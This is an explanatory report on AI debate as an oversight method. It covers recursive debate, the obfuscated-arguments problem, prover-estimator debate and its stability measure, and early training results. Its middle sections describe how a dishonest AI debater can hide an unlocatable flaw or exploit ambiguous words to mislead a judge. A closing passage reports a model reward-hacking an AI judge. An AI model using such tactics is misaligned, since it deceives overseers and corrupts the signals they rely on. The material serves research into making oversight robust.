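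An omission that barely lowers a summary's quality can be fatal when someone asks about the missing detail. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about past conversations from summaries alone. The system got 24.5% of 1,540 questions wrong, and missing information caused 41.3% of those errors. In one case, the summary recorded that Joanna had recommended a fantasy series to Nate but left out its title, so it couldn't be used to answer which books she had recommended.

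In a small test by Wu and colleagues, the final summaries contained the right answer to 10 of 100 questions about stories. When every call in the tree also received the question, the number rose to 29, but the model then had to reread the whole story for each question.

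## Debate over a decomposed argument: errors placed by an opponent

A book summary can survive many small errors partly because nobody chooses where they go. In a debate between two AI systems, a system arguing for a wrong answer can put its error where the other is least likely to find it. Researchers want to use such debates to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They hope that a person who couldn't check a whole argument could still judge a debate about it, because the two systems would narrow their disagreement to one small step.

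### One path through the tree

In recursive debate, one system answers a question and supports its answer with several subclaims. The other system picks a subclaim to dispute as false. The first system then splits that subclaim, the second picks again, and this continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide. Whoever is right about that claim wins the debate. The argument is a decomposition tree, but the debate follows only one path through it. With nine subclaims per claim and six levels of splits, the tree has 531,441 leaves, and the judge checks one of them.

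*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in 2019, illustrates this with a debate about prime numbers. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, the debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and the opponent objects that only four are. In the next round, the debater claims that two of those lie between 5 and 10, and the opponent objects that only one does. A judge who has never counted the primes up to 20 can now settle the debate by checking the numbers from 6 to 10.

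In an argument like this, every subclaim has to be true, so a single false one is fatal unless somebody catches it. If the opponent always picks the branch that contains the error, it catches every error, however large the tree is. The repair rate r is then 1 and every node has criticality 0.

The debaters could avoid recursion by writing out the whole argument, but this is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer through a fairly short computation, while a version that people could check step by step would be far too long to produce.

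### A flaw that neither side can find

Recursive debate works only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody, including the dishonest debater, can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest example relies on the fact that you can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. Computers can quickly run tests of this kind on numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding the factors of such a number can take far more computation than anyone has.

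Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The smaller of the two primes lies in exactly one range, so exactly one of the ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this from running a primality test, but would have to factor x to find out which claim is false. If the honest debater guesses, the chance of picking the right range is one in ten, and the chance of guessing right six rounds in a row is one in a million. After a wrong guess in any round, the debate ends at a true claim and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

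The judge can't rule against a debater just because the opponent is sure there is a mistake somewhere, because the dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof that the test works must contain an error that is hard to find. In this case, a judge might notice that searching for factors is a suspicious way to argue. Barnes and Christiano don't think the example would defeat a real debate, but they found other cases in which honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart.

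A similar construction works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then makes two subclaims, that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second subclaim is false. If A is false, the first subclaim is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. The debater can split each subclaim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and exactly one is false, so each is more than 99% likely to be true.

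The judge could ignore the debaters' choices and check random leaves. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the judge checks 20. If one false leaf is enough to make the argument fail, the judge has only a 2% chance of finding it. But if the argument fails only if at least 100 leaves are false, the judge has at least an 88% chance of finding a false leaf in any argument that fails. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough or robust enough for random checks to work.

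### Tests with people

Barnes and colleagues used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, one of which was wrong, in front of a judge who did not understand it. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

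Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team therefore gave each side 250 characters per round to make two to four claims and another 250 to object to the other side's claims. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose one objection as the subject of the next round.

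The new rules made it easier to exploit ambiguous words. In one wrong argument, a debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the total displacement of the ice and air increased, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack. To prevent this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be attacked. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could stand in for the copy.

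These rules did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The honest arguments were also long. One already had about 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it. The largest disagreement at any leaf was over whether a claim was practically certain or 96% likely. If 30 claims all have to be true and each has an independent 4% chance of being false, the whole argument holds only 29% of the time, so small doubts that look reasonable one by one can amount to rejecting the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which they think is probably unreasonable. They give worked examples but no win rates, so their evidence doesn't show how often such arguments would win.

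*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. For each step, at least four judges who had not read the review then estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

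The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw only the claim, the best cutoffs gave the right verdict 55% of the time. Adding quotations raised this to 65%, and adding subclaims as well raised it to 69%. After seeing the data, Ought chose separate cutoffs for each kind of tree, and another reasonable choice lowered the 69% to 55%. The difference between 65% and 69% is too small to show that adding subclaims helped.

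Even with the best cutoffs, only 42% of true claims passed the full trees, because a claim fails if even one step is wrongly rejected. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if rejections were independent, accepting each step 81% of the time would produce that 42%.

To examine the mistakes, Ought used a more lenient cutoff, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic view of history. The error was in the split, because the subclaims together did not establish the claim. The second expert could answer only with quotations, so they could not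 point out that evidence was missing.

### Random errors and placed errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a precise measure of how robust a step in an argument is. A node is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its subanswers is wrong with probability at most ε, the node's own answer is wrong with probability at most

ρ·ε.

This must hold for every ε and every correlation between the errors. The calculation assumes the node combines its subanswers correctly, so ρ measures only how much the node can amplify its children's errors in the worst case.

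Suppose a node requires nine subclaims to be true, and all of them are. If each subanswer is independently wrong 1% of the time, the node is wrong 8.6% of the time. An opponent can raise this only slightly, to 9%, by placing the errors so that no two occur in the same run. At that rate, ρ is 9.

Now suppose the node needs only a majority of the nine, and six are true. The answer changes only if at least two of the six true subclaims look false. With independent errors, this happens about 0.14% of the time. The opponent does best by making errors coincide. It can divide the six true subclaims into three pairs and make both answers in each pair wrong in the same 1% of runs, using different runs for each pair. Each subanswer is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the node is wrong 3% of the time, so ρ is 3.

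If m true subclaims support a majority and k of them must fail to overturn it, ρ is m/k. The table shows the result for nine subclaims with a 1% error rate.

| Node needs | True subclaims | Errors needed to change the answer | Wrong with independent errors | Wrong in the worst case | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 1 | 8.6% | 9% | 9 |
| A majority | 5 | 1 | 4.7% | 5% | 5 |
| A majority | 6 | 2 | 0.14% | 3% | 3 |
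| A majority | 7 | 3 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| A majority | 9 | 5 | 1 in 80 million | 1.8% | 1.8 |

The opponent increases the failure rate most where redundancy makes random errors harmless. It barely changes the failure rate of the node that needs all nine subclaims, but it makes the six-of-nine majority fail about 20 times as often and the unanimous majority about 1.5 million times as often. Redundancy still helps, since ρ falls from 9 to 1.8, but far less than it does against random errors. The effect resembles a common-cause failure in a fault tree, except that the opponent chooses which subclaims fail together.

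The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in this definition. An earlier version limited the conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and the new one limits their marginal probabilities, meaning how often each subanswer is wrong overall. The difference matters for redundant nodes. If each of the six true subclaims had at most a 1% chance of error regardless of the others, the six-of-nine majority would fail at most 0.15% of the time. A limit on marginal probabilities allows errors to occur in pairs, so the node can fail 3% of the time.

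### A debater who only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stability in a new form of debate that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits claims into subclaims, as before. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities, and the prover chooses which subclaim to examine next.

The estimator first gives the probability that the answer to the original question is yes. In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which determines whether the current claim would hold. The prover gains the gap between this result and the estimator's earlier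 probability if it named the right direction, and loses the gap if it named the wrong one.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance of being true and the prover called this too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply only a 50% chance, the prover earns 0.4 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. If the estimator's probabilities agree from one round to the next, the prover earns nothing on average. At the bottom of the tree, a person's judgment of a simple claim replaces the random draw.

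The weights rise by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 in the last round. With d levels of splits, the small initial reward for an answer that agrees with the estimator's first probability has a weight of 1/ρ^(d+1).

An example with two levels of splits and ρ = 3 shows why the weights have to rise. An honest prover gives the right answer, and a dishonest estimator rates it 27 points lower than it should. The prover loses 0.27 × 1/27 = 0.01 of its starting payment. To stay consistent, the estimator must then give the subclaims probabilities that make the answer fail 27% of the time. Since the split is stable with ρ = 3, at least one subclaim has to be off by 9 points or more, and the prover examines that one. In the next split at least one subclaim is off by 3 points, and a person judges it. The estimator loses 0.03, three times what it gained. If it stops lying earlier, it loses the same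 0.03 for being inconsistent, because the error is larger but the weight is smaller.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. One, called completeness, is that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and every split is ρ-stable. The other, soundness, is that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward down to at most

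P(prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. If η is small enough, a prover that is right 80% of the time earns less than one that is always right. From these results they derive that, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover's answers will be wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions, where ε is now a tolerance that the designers choose.

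The dishonest claim that x is prime no longer wins. The estimator runs a primality test and gives the claim a probability of zero. It also declares that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. If the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low for "no factor here", it gains 10 points the nine times in ten that it is right and loses 90 points the one time it is wrong. Its average gain is therefore zero unless it knows more than the estimator about where the factor is. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't win by choosing an unstable split.

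### How deep trees use up the savings

The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly with depth. With six levels of splits, it is 1/2,187 if ρ is 3 and about 1/4,800,000 if ρ is 9.

In ordinary recursive debate with nine subclaims per split and six levels of splits, an honest challenger who has to guess would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 9^6 = 531,441 debates, so training would almost never reward honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their form of debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful signal, where d is the number of levels, or 729 here if ρ is 3. That is fewer than ordinary debate needs whenever ρ is smaller than the number of subclaims per split.

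A saving on each question requires a much smaller ρ. The soundness result is useful only if η is smaller than the reward it protects, 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator's computation grows as 1/η². It therefore grows as ρ^(2(d+1)). With q subclaims per split, the full tree has q^d leaves. Leaving out all other factors, debate is cheaper than reading every leaf only if

ρ^(2(d+1)) < q^d, or ρ < q^(d/(2(d+1))).

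The limit approaches the square root of q as trees get deeper. With nine subclaims it approaches 3, and at six levels it is 2.56. A tree of six-of-nine majorities is therefore too fragile, because 3^14 is nine times the number of leaves. With seven-of-nine majorities, the estimator's figure falls to about a quarter of the number of leaves.

The factors left out are large. One is q·2^(3q), because the estimator has to handle every combination of subclaims. It is 128 for two subclaims and about 1.2 billion for nine, so nine-way splits would be worthwhile only in an enormous tree. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less computation. They still favour splits into a few subclaims, but the redundancy that lowers ρ needs many.

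### True arguments that lose

If a claim has q subclaims and needs all of them, ρ is q, so the saving disappears. Long calculations and mathematical proofs usually have this form. For example, a prover could split the claim that a million Towers of Hanoi moves are right into one subclaim for each half, then divide each half again, for about 20 levels. Each split needs both of its subclaims, so ρ is 2. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is about one in two million, and the estimator's computation grows with the square of the number of moves.

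If the designers set ρ lower than this to save computation, an honest prover can lose with a true argument, because a dishonest estimator can spread small doubts over many subclaims, with no single doubt large enough for the prover to benefit from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one. They also think people should be suspicious of an argument about uncertain matters that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims.

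The prover needs only one stable way of splitting the question, and training should push it to look for one. For a large change to a program, it could provide enough tests that the program would probably still be right if any one of them were unreliable. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters submit proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for claims that rest on evidence. Another of their examples is whether most studies support a drug. If two thirds of a large set of studies do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority, so ρ is 4 however large the set is.

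The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate even if honest answers earn more overall.

### Limiting the errors on each path

Another way to restrict an opponent is to limit the number of errors it can place on any path from a leaf to the root. Theorists have studied this for formulas made of AND and OR gates, where a faulty gate passes on one of its inputs instead of combining them, much like a parent that reads only one of its subanswers. The opponent chooses which gates fail and which input each passes on.

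Suppose a formula consists of one gate, x AND y, where x is false and y is true. A single fault that makes the gate output y makes the result wrongly true. Now suppose three levels of AND gates replace that gate, with seven gates in total and eight inputs at the bottom. The path from the top gate to each input takes three turns, each left or right. The input is x if at least two of the turns are left, and y otherwise.

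If the opponent can corrupt only one gate on each path, it can still corrupt up to four of the seven gates, for example the whole bottom row. Even so, the result remains false when x is false. One path from the top turns left at every working gate and follows the opponent's choice at a faulty one. At least two of its three turns go left, so it ends at x, and every gate on it passes "false" upwards. If y is the false input, the same argument works with right turns, and if both are true, no fault can make the result false.

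This construction protects against one fault in every three gates on a path, but only if the opponent can't concentrate its faults. If ten such blocks are stacked, each path has 30 gates, and an opponent that may corrupt a tenth of them can put two of its three faults in the same block and break it. Kalai, Lewko and Rao, and later Braverman and colleagues, proved that better constructions can survive a bounded fraction of faults on every path, wherever the opponent places them. Their results would not protect a decomposition tree against a node that invents an answer, since no structure below the root can help if the root does this.

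### Training debaters

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, using the 2025 version of the method. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and larger models judged the final claims. Training updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, for up to 100 rounds. The debates did not lead to truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

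Guan and Hou attribute this result to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, and argue that the small scale is not the only cause. However, in their test without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, which suggests that the model was too weak for the task. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory its reward is the opposite of the prover's. The result is a reason for caution about moving from theory to training, but it is weak evidence about stronger models.

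Experiments with simpler debates have been more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems with known answers. A single model trained to please an AI judge kept earning higher scores, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models debated in front of the judge, both the scores and the accuracy rose.

*When does debate help a weak judge* tested debates about code, logic and mathematics in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. The judge did as well after the solution and the critic's opening speech as it did after further rebuttals. A critic that can point out an error immediately doesn't need more rounds, so questions with hidden flaws would better test whether recursion helps.
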